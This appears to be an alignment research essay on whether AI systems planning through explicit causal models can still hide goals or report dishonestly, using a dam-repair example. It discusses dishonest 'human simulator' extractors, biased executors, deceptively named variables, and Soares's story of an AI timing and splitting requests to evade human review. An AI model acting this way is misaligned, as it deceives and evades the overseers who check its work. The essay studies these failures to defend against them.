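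Several of their assumptions make honesty easier to achieve than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers use the same variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The theorem is more troubling because it holds even under these favorable conditions. The stronger result about learnable mistakes keeps Richens and Everitt's restriction to unmediated decisions, so it doesn't directly cover a forecast that leads to repairs. The main theorem doesn't need this restriction.

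Friedl and colleagues define honesty for agents that assert a single value, so their definition fits an extractor less well, because an extractor writes probabilities. Whether a gate's chance of being faulty is 0.1 or 0.3, it is most likely sound, so "the gate is sound" is the honest answer in both cases and the definition can't distinguish the two probabilities. The proof should still apply to extractors. If the evaluator is always right during training, the chance of a fault equals the chance that the evaluator will report one, and an extractor could learn to write either. The theorem doesn't cover which arrows belong in the model.

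### Does the Scientist AI need a full solution?

Friedl and colleagues say that their results, which concern whether honesty is certain, also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues, in a paper that shares an author with theirs, say that the Scientist AI's safety guarantees don't require a full solution to the problem. These claims are compatible because serious harm can be unlikely even when honesty isn't certain.

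The theorem may not apply to the Scientist AI. No evaluator grades its answers, and its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which gives a single probability for each question, including questions about latent variables. If training could measure the Predictor's distance from the posterior on every question, only the honest Predictor would have zero loss. The proof would then fail, because it needs a second optimal Predictor.

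Nobody can calculate the posterior probability that the gate is faulty and use it as a label, so training can only check how well the Predictor's answers explain the records and fit together. If the gate's actual condition always matched what engineers would conclude about it throughout the records, a Predictor that confused the two could score as well as an honest one. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by assuming that statements keep their ordinary meanings. A solution to eliciting latent knowledge would have to establish much of what they assume.

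The Scientist AI has an advantage over the SmartVault's reporter, which learns only from people's answers. The Scientist AI keeps facts separate from claims, and it has to explain both the contractor's letter and the motor currents. If the data include enough cases where the contractor was wrong, treating the contractor's claims as facts will lower its score. The design is weakest where people are consistently wrong and no measurement in the data reveals their error.

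Suppose training produced a human simulator anyway. LawZero's second line of defence is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which few Predictors make. But a human simulator makes coordinated errors by following a single rule: report what a competent person would believe. As a guardrail, it would approve every answer whose harm people couldn't foresee. Auditors would find no suspicious plan in its explanations, because it wouldn't have one. Since competent people are usually right, it would be fairly accurate on most questions, so training might not move away from it quickly.

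In his talk, Bengio described the worst case as a system that answers "unknown" to everything people couldn't deduce themselves. A human simulator is worse, because it is confidently wrong whenever people are. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee against confident errors assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it receives in deployment. This requires generalising from training to deployment, which is where an evaluation simulator fails.

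LawZero is right that preventing a catastrophe requires less than complete honesty. But someone reading the causal model to look for a hidden goal needs the model's values to be honest, and the design supports their honesty with assumptions and informal arguments.

### Simple extractors

The other replies are meant to make training select an honest extractor over a dishonest one with the same score. One option is to penalise complexity, because the direct translator (the honest extractor) only has to specify how each human concept appears in the network, while the human simulator (the dishonest one) needs a whole model of how people reason.

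Christiano and colleagues object that the direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor does, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, the rule for counting the people in a room from those atoms might be longer than a simulation of human reasoning.

At the dam, a complexity penalty would work best against the extractor that adds 0.2 in renewal years, because the extra term needs another input and never improves the score if the training labels are right. The penalty is less useful against a human simulator, because a network that predicts the engineers' letters probably already represents what they believe about the gate. A very simple extractor could read that belief instead of the gate's actual condition.

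Penalising computation time is somewhat more promising. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the direct translator can reuse its results, while the human simulator has to repeat the reasoning from a person's point of view. But if that reasoning is easy in the training cases, repeating it may take less time than translating a huge network. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether harder training cases would solve this.

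"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising reporters that wait for the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. In its counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can work out that people will see nothing wrong before it works out whether the robber will steal the diamond. A reporter can then answer sooner by reporting what people will believe than by answering honestly.

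### Separately trained extractors

Developers could train a separate extractor for each variable. The one for gate faults would receive only the gate's records, so it couldn't respond directly to the contract's status. This would stop the extractor from adding 0.2 in renewal years, unless the gate's records revealed which years those were. It would also reduce accuracy somewhat if the contract did affect the gate.

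Christiano and colleagues consider reporters that each answer a single question, hoping that training will favour a small translator over a full simulation of a person. The objection about very large predictors applies here too. Training the extractors separately also doesn't help if the same people label the data for all of them. If engineers who trusted the inspection reports labelled the data for gate faults, spillway debris and reservoir level, all three extractors could learn to report what the engineers would believe.

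*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. At the dam, some labels might come from reading the report, others from testing the motor, and others from dismantling the gate. The proposal draws on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, without using labels, Burns and colleagues found directions in language models' internal activity that track whether statements are true. But the model might take "ideal evaluator" to mean a slightly better engineer than any in the data, and feedback on the training cases wouldn't distinguish that reading from the intended one.

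### Extractors checked against one another

The operator could compare two extractors trained on different evidence. In a year with an exaggerated report, one that used only the reports might write 0.3 and one that used only motor currents might write 0.1. The operator would then know to inspect the gate. The comparison works only if the extractors' errors are independent. If the same engineers labelled both sets of training data, the extractors might agree on the wrong number.

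Christiano and colleagues consider a similar check that compares a single reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two cases have nearly identical footage and actions, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across cases it hadn't seen, which might take more computation than answering honestly. They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists and could sometimes require little computation, but they say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

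Another test attaches the reporter to a different predictor that represents its predictions in the same way. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so its answers should remain plausible. A direct translator depends on the details of the original predictor, so it should produce nonsense. However, a dishonest reporter could pass the test by recognising the original predictor and deliberately giving nonsense answers for any other. This would be easy if the original predictor had a short description, as a simulation of basic physics might.

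In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent. Developers may not need one, since a method that works on the networks they actually train would be enough. The most direct method would be to find the network's estimate of the gate's condition and compare it with what the extractor wrote. But any tool that finds that estimate is also an extractor, and the developers would need a reason to trust it.

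## Can the goal sit in the part that runs the model?

An explicit causal model describes causes and effects, but not what anyone should do about them. The dam model puts the probability of a breach at 0.0532 and predicts that repairing the gate would lower it to 0.028. Whether the repair is worth its price depends on a rule outside the model. Until now the operator has applied that rule, ordering repairs when the forecast reaches 0.10. Suppose the operator hands the decision to the executor.

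The extractor is honest, and the model lists the contract's status (C) because it affects the price of repairs. C has no effect on the gate, so the forecast is 0.0532 every year. But the executor lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 when C is true, so the contractor gets its repairs in exactly the renewal years, even though every number in the model is correct.

The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because C is in the model and the executor may use it. Even if C weren't in the model, the executor could favour the contractor with a constant bias, such as a threshold of 0.05 every year.

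The lower threshold might have an innocent explanation. If only the gate's condition varies, a repair reduces the chance of a breach by the forecast minus 0.028, which is 0.072 at a threshold of 0.10 and 0.022 at a threshold of 0.05. The lower threshold would therefore make sense if the contractor charged less than a third as much for repairs in renewal years. A reader could check the price in the model, but would first have to know about the threshold.

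### Behaviour does not reveal the reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why the executor's goal can't be inferred from its decisions alone. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any decision-maker. It splits a decision-maker into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Its first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

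At a forecast of 0.0532, the executor's policy is to order repairs in renewal years and not in others. Let the reward R be 1 for the action this policy takes and 0 for the alternative. Three quite different pairs then produce the same decisions:

| Planner | Reward | Renewal year | Ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | R | repairs (1 against 0) | no repairs (1 against 0) |
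| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −R | repairs (−1 against 0) | no repairs (−1 against 0) |
| Fixed rule: "repair if C is true" | none | repairs | no repairs |

The first pair describes an executor that favours repairs in renewal years. The second describes one that opposes them and gets every decision wrong, and the third describes one with no preferences.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the anti-rational pair, absurd as it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the length hardly changes. All three pairs in the table are also close to the shortest possible, since each is easy to construct from the policy itself. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is probably longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann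 argue for this without proving it.

Knowing the world model is of limited help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows both the environment and the whole policy. In a causal bottleneck, the explicit model does rule out explanations in which the executor had false beliefs. The executor worked from a breach probability of 0.0532, so overestimating that probability can't be why it ordered repairs. But the observer still can't tell which of the three pairs is correct. Inverse reinforcement learning can derive a goal from a policy and a model only by assuming something about how well the agent plans.

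Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. For people, these assumptions have to come from outside the data, but engineers may be able to read an executor's planner. If the planner's code picks the action with the highest score, only the first pair in the table is consistent with it.

The ambiguity matters to the dam's operator mainly when somebody changes the executor. All three versions favour the contractor in the same years, which is enough to count as a hidden goal. But if an engineer installed a rational planner and kept the old reward, the first version would behave as before, the second would reverse its decisions, and the third would have nothing to maximise.

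### Goals in code world models

The separation between model and goal is easy to see in systems like WorldCoder, which plan with a world model written as program code. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one regularity in an Atari game. One might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies. The system fits a weight to each program, discards those with very low weights, and multiplies the weighted predictions together to get probabilities for what happens next.

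For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must reach a key, the resulting model has more than 4,000 lines. The system started from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames in which the player never scored. With a planner attached, it collected the key, though only 5 of 9 planning attempts succeeded. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored zero after 20 million steps. In Pong, the planner lost by about 12 points on average, while PPO won by 17, also after 20 million steps.

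The world model assigns no value to the key. People tell the planner which object the player should touch, and this acts as the reward. Naming a ladder instead of the key would change the agent's behaviour without any edit to the world model. The planner rates each imagined position by its distance from the chosen object, which acts as a value function, an estimate of how promising a state is. The search method also favours some paths over others. One version backs out of any path on which the player is bound to die, and another is optimistic because it rates a position by its best continuation instead of the average.

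*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) also kept goals out of the learning stage. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of a hostile open-world game from a single episode, without rewards. A language model explores the game, instructed to discover as many of its mechanics as possible, and then proposes laws, each with a condition and an effect. To test OneLife, the researchers mixed the true next state with alternatives that broke the game's rules. OneLife ranked the true state first only 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for PoE-World's method of fitting weights and 8.5 percent for random guessing. It beat PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios.

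To test planning, the researchers wrote three reward functions, which measured damage per second against zombies, stones collected and swords made. They also wrote two plans for each reward. OneLife's model ranked each pair of plans in the same order as the real game. The same laws worked with all three rewards, so a reader couldn't have told from the laws which reward was in use.

The model overrated one of the weaker plans, predicting 1.67 damage per second for fighting immediately when the true figure was 1.0. A planner searching thousands of plans would tend to pick the ones its model overrated, so even an executor with no hidden goal can make bad choices.

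In both systems, the goal is easy to find because people wrote it in code. Neither project tried to learn a reward function, and neither tested for hidden goals.

### Short, public code

The obvious remedy is to keep the executor short, freeze its code before use and publish it. The dam's executor only has to add four products and compare the total with 0.10. If a line changed the threshold in renewal years, anyone who read the code would see it.

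Researchers were building reasoning systems like this in 2023, mostly to get more reliable answers. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes one of them, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which translates a question into a formal language such as Python, Datalog or PDDL and then solves the formal version. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses a language model for the translation and a deterministic solver for the answer. The solver's answer is sure to follow from the translated problem, but it applies to the original question only if the translation is correct.

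*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) calls the two stages planning and execution, and points out that the same language model can do both. The executor is then a trained network again, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the written plan.

A reliable solver also leaves the extractor as the main source of error. *Logic-of-Thought* (2025) traces all the failures it examined on Sudoku and a block-stacking puzzle to the language model's misreading of the starting position. These mistakes were few, unintentional and easy for people to spot. Publishing the executor's code wouldn't help against a biased extractor.

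### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

Even public code may have to make a choice that the causal model leaves open. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if the newspaper printed them. A perfect model of the bank's customers could be used to find all three, but not to choose between them.

A very crude prediction rule can influence people. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because people adapted to it. The rise came from cases in which the AI always predicted two boxes. An observer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the AI was getting better at predicting.

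The Scientist AI's scaffold uses written criteria to make this choice. If no forecast would confirm itself, it can pick one that comes close. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) lists some of the suggested criteria: calibration, how close a forecast comes to confirming itself, and a lower predicted probability of harm. All three bank forecasts confirm themselves exactly, so the choice would probably depend on the predicted probability of harm, and the scaffold would print 0.1. Choosing this way steers the outcome, but towards a goal that people chose openly.

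Heitzig would prefer to remove the choice, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever discretion it has. He proposes publishing a set of probabilities. Let *f*(*S*) be the chance of a run if the newspaper prints the set *S*. He requires that

*S* = { *f*(*T*) : *T* ⊆ *S* }.

Readers may narrow the published set to any part *T* and act on that part. The requirement means that the set contains exactly the probabilities that can result. Several sets can satisfy it, but by the Knaster–Tarski theorem one of them is contained in all the others, and the rule is to publish that one.

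The calculation is easy if the answer has to be an interval, if higher forecasts make a run more likely, and if a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.3 would lower it to 0.246, printing 0.246 would lower it to about 0.195, and repeating this step would bring it down towards 0.1. The newspaper therefore prints "between 0.1 and 0.3".

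This makes the answer vaguer, and the scaffold is designed to release a single output. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. For the bank, the answer would then be "between 0.1 and 0.9", which is nearly useless. People still have to choose between the two versions, but they can do it once, before they know what the questions will be.

Another way to avoid the choice is to use a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which the answer goes unread only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. For the bank, the oracle would print 0.3. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because people do read the answer. Once they read 0.3, the true chance would be 0.246. An error of about 0.05 might be acceptable in return for having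 only one possible answer, but the error would be larger if customers reacted more strongly.

All these rules depend on estimates from a trained predictor. In the bank example, repeated forecasting leads to 0.1 from a starting point just below 0.6 and to 0.9 from one just above it. Suppose the chance of a run with no forecast is 0.59, but the predictor estimates it at 0.61. Heitzig's rule would then publish "between 0.61 and 0.9" instead of "between 0.1 and 0.59", with no change to the public code. Such errors are hard to catch because, as Heitzig notes, only the answer the oracle gives can be compared with an outcome.

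### Where learned parts return

Short code also struggles with large problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is at least 100 moves away and each move has 8 possible actions, so PoE-World's planner relied on shortcuts that people had designed for such games. In their conference slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues say planning with such detailed models is hard and needs more abstraction.

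Suppose an executor has to schedule repairs at 200 dams over ten years from a shared budget. With one yes-or-no decision per dam per year, there are about 10^602 possible schedules, so engineers would probably train a network, called a learned value function, to estimate which partial schedules are promising. The network could rate schedules that benefit the contractor slightly higher.

Public code could limit the damage by using the network only to suggest schedules. The code would calculate the cost and expected breaches of each suggestion from the explicit model, then pick the best one. A biased network couldn't make a bad schedule look good, but it could leave out good schedules that gave the contractor less work. The operator could test for this by adding schedules from another source and checking how often the code picked them.

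Replacing the search with a trained neural network would take less computation to run. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also trained a network to play inside their world model before it played the real game. It then needed about 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, instead of a million. But a network trained this way chooses its actions directly from what it observes. It uses the world model only during training, so its decisions don't pass through a causal bottleneck, however readable that model may be.

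Learned parts can also come after the executor. In *Logic-LM*, either a language model or fixed rules translate the solver's answer into ordinary language. If a language model did this at the dam, it could describe 0.0532 as "a serious risk" in renewal years and "a low risk" in other years. An operator who read only the summary might order repairs, even if the extractor were honest and the executor public. Publishing the number next to the summary would make the difference in wording easy to spot.

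## Can the choice of variables hide a goal?

Engineers can check the extractor's numbers against the gate only if everyone agrees on what counts as a gate fault. Somebody has to choose the model's variables and define them, and those choices can hide a goal even when the extractor fills in every value truthfully and the executor's code is public.

### Proxies, merged variables and drifted names

Suppose engineers now inspect the gate before each forecast, so the extractor writes "true" or "false" for a gate fault instead of a probability. The forecast is 0.28 with a fault and 0.028 without one. As before, the contract is up for renewal one year in four and has no effect on the gate. In a renewal year with a sound gate, the honest forecast is 0.028 and the operator has no reason to order repairs. Naming can fail in three ways that still get the contractor its repairs.

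The model can leave out the variable that the goal depends on and use a proxy for it. Suppose the contractor slowly lowers the reservoir in every renewal year to take measurements for its bid, and the operator lowers it for other reasons in one in ten ordinary years. The model lists "reservoir lowered", with an arrow to the breach and a rule that adds 0.08 to the probability, so the forecast is 0.108 in every renewal year with a sound gate. The variable's name and value are both accurate. Lowering this reservoir slowly does no harm, but a reader might accept the arrow because lowering a reservoir quickly can weaken an earth dam.

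The test that worked on the opaque predictor would fail here, because it holds the reservoir fixed and the forecast now depends on the reservoir. The analyst would instead have to change the contract and let everything that depends on it change too.

The model can also merge several states into one variable. Suppose "gate defect" covers both a jammed gate, which raises the chance of a breach to 0.28, and a rusty one, which leaves it at 0.028. The contractor looks for rust only in renewal years, and always finds some. "Gate defect" is then true in every renewal year and in the 10 percent of ordinary years when the gate jams, which together make up 32.5 percent of all years. The gate is jammed in about 31 percent of the years with a defect, so the correct chance of a breach given a defect is about 0.106, and the operator orders repairs. Comparing the forecasts with the dam's record would reveal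 nothing, because the forecasts are right on average.

Every model has to merge some states. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a world model's state has to keep some information and discard the rest to support a function such as prediction or planning. For example, a model that only budgets the inspectors' time could safely use one variable for both rust and jams.

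Finally, a variable's meaning can drift away from its name. Suppose "gate fault" has come to be true whenever the gate is faulty or the contract is up for renewal. The forecast is then 0.28 in every renewal year, even though the graph has the same variables, arrows and numbers as an honest one. Unlike the dishonest extractor, which wrote false values for a variable with a settled meaning, this system writes values that are true by its own definition. A detector that compared what the network represents with what it writes would therefore find no conflict. Researchers call the extra information carried by such a variable "leakage" and have measured it in trained networks.

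Drift is a particular risk when a variable is discovered first and named later. Some methods can infer from data that several measurements share an unmeasured cause, but not what that cause is. *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that earlier research focused on where such variables sit in the graph and overlooked what they mean. Its method uses a group of language-model agents to supply the meaning, so the label is a guess made by another trained system.

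| Naming failure | Variable in the model | Forecast in a renewal year with a sound gate | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | gate fault | 0.028 | nothing |
| Proxy | reservoir lowered | 0.108 | the arrow to the breach |
| Merged states | gate defect | 0.106 | one number covers two conditions |
| Drifted name | gate fault | 0.28 | the name |

### Deception without a deceptive step

Searching the list of variables for anything that looks like deception may not be enough to find it. *Deep Deceptiveness*, which Nate Soares posted in March 2023 under the name So8res, argues that deception can result from many steps that are each harmless and useful.

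Soares tells a story, which he calls fanciful, about an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory. Its training has given it mechanisms that shut down any thought resembling deception. After preparing its longest set of instructions yet, the AI runs a routine check and finds that delays grow rapidly with the length of the instructions. It extrapolates that this set might lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI investigates and finds that delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions, and on what kind of questions the operators asked that day. Its next thoughts would be about avoiding review, so the mechanisms shut them down.

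A monitoring process detects that the investigation has stalled and tries the general technique of translating the problem into an abstract graph and searching for a route to a goal. Some nodes stand for operators, and the edge weights reflect how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The mechanisms against deception don't activate, because they have never had to work on graphs. Extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

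Soares concludes that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, and that a system good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one. Developers could make this untrue by building an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve. Or they could prevent the AI from ever combining its techniques in this way, which he thinks requires a much deeper understanding of its workings than people expect.

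The story shows how this could happen but gives no evidence about how likely it is. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would use graph search instead of something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair. A later reviewer called the post a substantial influence but wanted the idea developed "with less reliance on stories".

Xu also pointed out that many researchers want to train AIs to report their reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive thoughts. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would run into a similar problem, because the honesty wouldn't keep pace with the AI's abilities.

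A causal bottleneck would help with part of this. The plan in the story comes from a graph of who checks what, which is already close to an explicit causal model. If the AI had to write down that graph with accurate names before using it, a reader would see that a plan for ordering experiments included variables for the operators' vigilance. The reader could then ask why those variables were there, even if none was called "deception".

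But the AI could probably reach much the same plan with a model that listed only a request's length, its novelty, the weekday and the delay. The first three would be proxies for the operators' attention, and "delay" would combine delays from slow machinery and human review. The model would look like an ordinary scheduling model to a reader. An experiment could expose the proxies, because the model implies that long requests are slow even when nobody reviews them.

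The story also requires a system that searches for plans. A public executor that only adds four products can't translate its problem into a new format, so Soares's argument applies mainly to the extractor and to executors that use learned planners.

### Natural latents

If the choice of variables were pure convention, a reader would have little to check their names against. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the problem that two models can make identical predictions using completely different variables. Wentworth and Lorell note that concepts still seem to converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks.

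Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent, Alice, can be certain that her variable is a function of whatever variable another agent, Bob, uses. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each of them has a latent variable, meaning one that isn't directly observed, which explains all of the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice can be certain exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

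- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it from any large region of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one region give no further information about a distant one.

In one direction, everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. This includes Λ, so Bob's variable determines Λ. In the other direction, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable. His variable determines Λ in both cases only if Alice can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

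Suppose a jammed gate at the dam shows up clearly in both the motor current and the water flow, and these measurements have nothing else in common. "Gate jammed" is then a natural latent, and any model that explains why the two measurements are correlated has to contain that information. The drifted variable, "jammed or up for renewal", fails the redundancy condition. The motor current shows whether the gate is jammed but not whether the contract is up for renewal, so knowing the current still leaves about 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the variable. An analyst could use this remaining uncertainty to detect the drift.

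The guarantee has limits. Bob's variable determines Alice's but may contain more, so a predictor could use a variable that records both the jam and the contract. The two variables are guaranteed to contain the same information only if Bob's is also a natural latent. Natural latents don't always exist. For example, early wear might affect the motor current but not the flow, in which case it would fail the redundancy condition. A natural variable can also be a proxy, as "reservoir lowered" is.

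### Compressing the world into readable code

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* relies on natural abstractions to produce a world model that people can read. It starts by observing that people understand complicated things in chunks, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. Each step fits in working memory once the earlier steps are understood. Ruthenis takes this as evidence that the world itself is structured this way, with parts that are independent given a higher-level state, which is the information they share.

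This structure should also give the shortest complete description of the world, because a higher-level variable encodes shared information once instead of repeating it for every part. A sufficiently powerful compression process should therefore find it. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* defines the task as mapping a universe's full low-level histories to their shortest descriptions.

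To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. If another language suited the world better, the process could define that language in Python and then use it, but the definition would count towards the total length. A definition that used a neural network would be very long, because it would have to write out every parameter separately. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, so a reader could trace any unfamiliar term back to plain Python.

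He thinks the computation is feasible because human brains manage something similar. He also thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn. In his plan, only the output has to be symbolic, and the process that finds it can work in any way.

Compression would discourage the drift in the meaning of "gate fault" in the dam example. In a renewal year with a sound gate, a model that gives a breach a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.028 uses about 0.33 extra bits on average to encode whether the dam breached. The definition of "gate fault" must also include an extra clause about the contract. That clause is short, so the penalty is much smaller than for a neural network, but a reader could find the clause in the code.

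Merged states are harder to rule out. Ruthenis wants a lossless description, which would have to keep rust and jams separate because the inspection records list them separately. But if the process only had to predict breaches, separating them would save about 0.03 bits a year. Over 20 years that is 0.6 bits, fewer than it would take to define another variable, so the shortest model would keep the merged "gate defect".

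Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, but much of the agenda is unfinished. He has no formal account yet of how to recognise a known abstraction in new data, as when a newspaper's front page describes different events each day. He also has only preliminary ideas for assembling the right datasets. That task is circular, because choosing suitable samples for learning abstractions requires already knowing the abstractions.

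He also worries that the compressing process could acquire goals of its own, because producing a world model powerful enough to be useful would take strong optimisation. Developers would have to make sure this didn't happen. He is cautiously optimistic, but says he might cut the agenda short if this proves harder than he expects. The compressing process is an extractor, and it could be biased even if the Python it writes is readable.

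### Objections to the agenda

One commenter argued that a good world model requires agency, because there is always more to learn about the world and a system has to want something to decide what to study. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could learn far more about them than anyone has ever known. Ruthenis replied that developers could choose the data, and that the model could store simple concepts that a human operator combines for some purpose.

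Even so, the choice of data and variables would reflect somebody's interests. A dam model with a dozen variables about the gate and none about the spillway could be accurate in every detail and still lead the operator to pay companies that repair gates.

Another commenter, who works on program induction (the search for programs that explain data), said the plan needed a major revolution in that field. The field has long used neural methods and hierarchical representations, and the commenter couldn't see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis answered that a problem that is daunting with one field's tools can be easy with another's, and that he was relying on a different line of theory. His answer doesn't settle the matter, because two of his three subproblems still lack a formal statement.

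Another objection is based on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis responded that something complex can still be readable. Nobody could hold all of Wikipedia in their head, but people can find what they need in it. This seems right, but someone looking for a hidden goal may not know where in the model to look.

One critic rejected the premise that people can read their own world models, citing researchers' taste in problems as a counterexample. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that an interpretable world model from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Ruthenis had meant only that people can reason with concepts like "cat" and "tree", and he conceded that they can't break most of their concepts into basic operations.

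Agents inside the model are another problem. Predicting the world means representing the people and systems that act in it, and a detailed enough simulation of an agent might try to influence whoever is running it. Ruthenis considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail and suggests using data without agents where possible, as in biology or physics. That wouldn't work for the dam, because the contractor and the operator both affect what happens.

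### Marking the people in the model

If a model has to include people, it might help to mark which variables belong to them. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post, proposes an agent that ignores any influence its decision might have on other agents, to remove its incentive to deceive them. Before choosing, the agent cuts the last link on every path in its causal graph from its decision to another agent's.

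The proposal requires a graph in which the agents are already tagged. If the graph represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of which is an agent, the agent cuts nothing and the guarantees disappear. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that a single node might represent vases, conveyor belts and people. Splitting the node could separate out the people, and the commenter thought even imperfect tagging would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

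In another exchange under the post, two people discussed whether such a model would be easier to inspect than a neural network. One suggested that the whole causal model might be just two arrows, one from the data to a box that imitates human deliberation and one from the box to an action. The box could be completely opaque. To look inside, people would have to decide how far to break it down, and at a fine enough level the causal model might be no clearer than a network.

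The other participant expected a competitive agent to need a more detailed model of the human, but gave three reasons why that model would still be easier to read than a network. People would know which part of the graph represented the human. The variables describing the human would all be in that part, whereas a network could spread them anywhere. And causal relations that a network might compute in a strange, indirect way would be explicit in the graph.

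The sceptic replied that a system could meet the formal requirement without being transparent to people. To model one person, the system might also rely mostly on a general model of humans, which could itself be spread out. Both leaned towards thinking causal models would be clearer, but the sceptic had no principled reason to expect this and thought it depended on the model using good concepts.

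Tags would help with the proxy at the dam. The contractor decides whether to lower the reservoir in a renewal year, so a tag would show that the forecast depends on something the contractor controls. A reader could then see the conflict of interest without knowing when the contract is up for renewal.

### What a rule for naming variables would need

A naming rule would have to tie each variable to a measurement. "Gate fault" might mean that the motor fails to raise the gate by one metre within ten minutes. This definition excludes rust and the contract, and engineers who disagree about a value can test the motor. Two independent measurements for each variable would be better, as in the redundancy condition, so that tampering with one instrument isn't enough to change the value unnoticed.

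Definitions on paper don't show what a trained variable responds to, so the rule would also need tests under intervention:

- Free a jammed gate in a renewal year. "Gate fault" should become false, and a drifted variable would stay true.
- Change the contract's status and let the consequences follow. If the forecast changes, the analyst should find out which variable carried the change and whether its effect on the dam is real.
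- Remove a "gate defect" in different ways, by treating the rust or by freeing the gate. If only one of these makes a breach less likely, the variable has merged states that need separate numbers.
- Lower the reservoir in an ordinary year and measure the strain on the dam. If there is none, the arrow from "reservoir lowered" to the breach is wrong.

Some of these tests are impractical or impossible. Nobody can destroy customers' confidence in a bank as an experiment, and there may be no agreed way to measure it. Analysts could edit the input records and run the extractor again, but that would test only how the system responds, not whether the arrows in its causal model match the world. A human simulator would also pass any test in which the engineers judging the results were fooled.

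Strict definitions could also make the forecasts less accurate. If the network had learned a useful warning sign that nobody knew how to measure, the rule would exclude it from the model until somebody worked out what it was.

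## Do networks trained to decide through named concepts keep to them?

The drifted "gate fault" variable at the dam was hypothetical, but researchers have measured the same problem in real networks. A concept bottleneck model takes an input such as an x-ray, predicts concepts that people have named, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into such a model. Their networks graded arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

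The part that predicts the concepts is an extractor, and the part that predicts the label is an executor, which here is also a trained network. The concepts have no arrows between them and needn't cause the label. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. Editing the network's value for swelling would then change the predicted grade, even though making a knee swell wouldn't cause arthritis. Experiments on these networks can still show whether a variable carries only the information its name implies, but not whether a causal model is correct.

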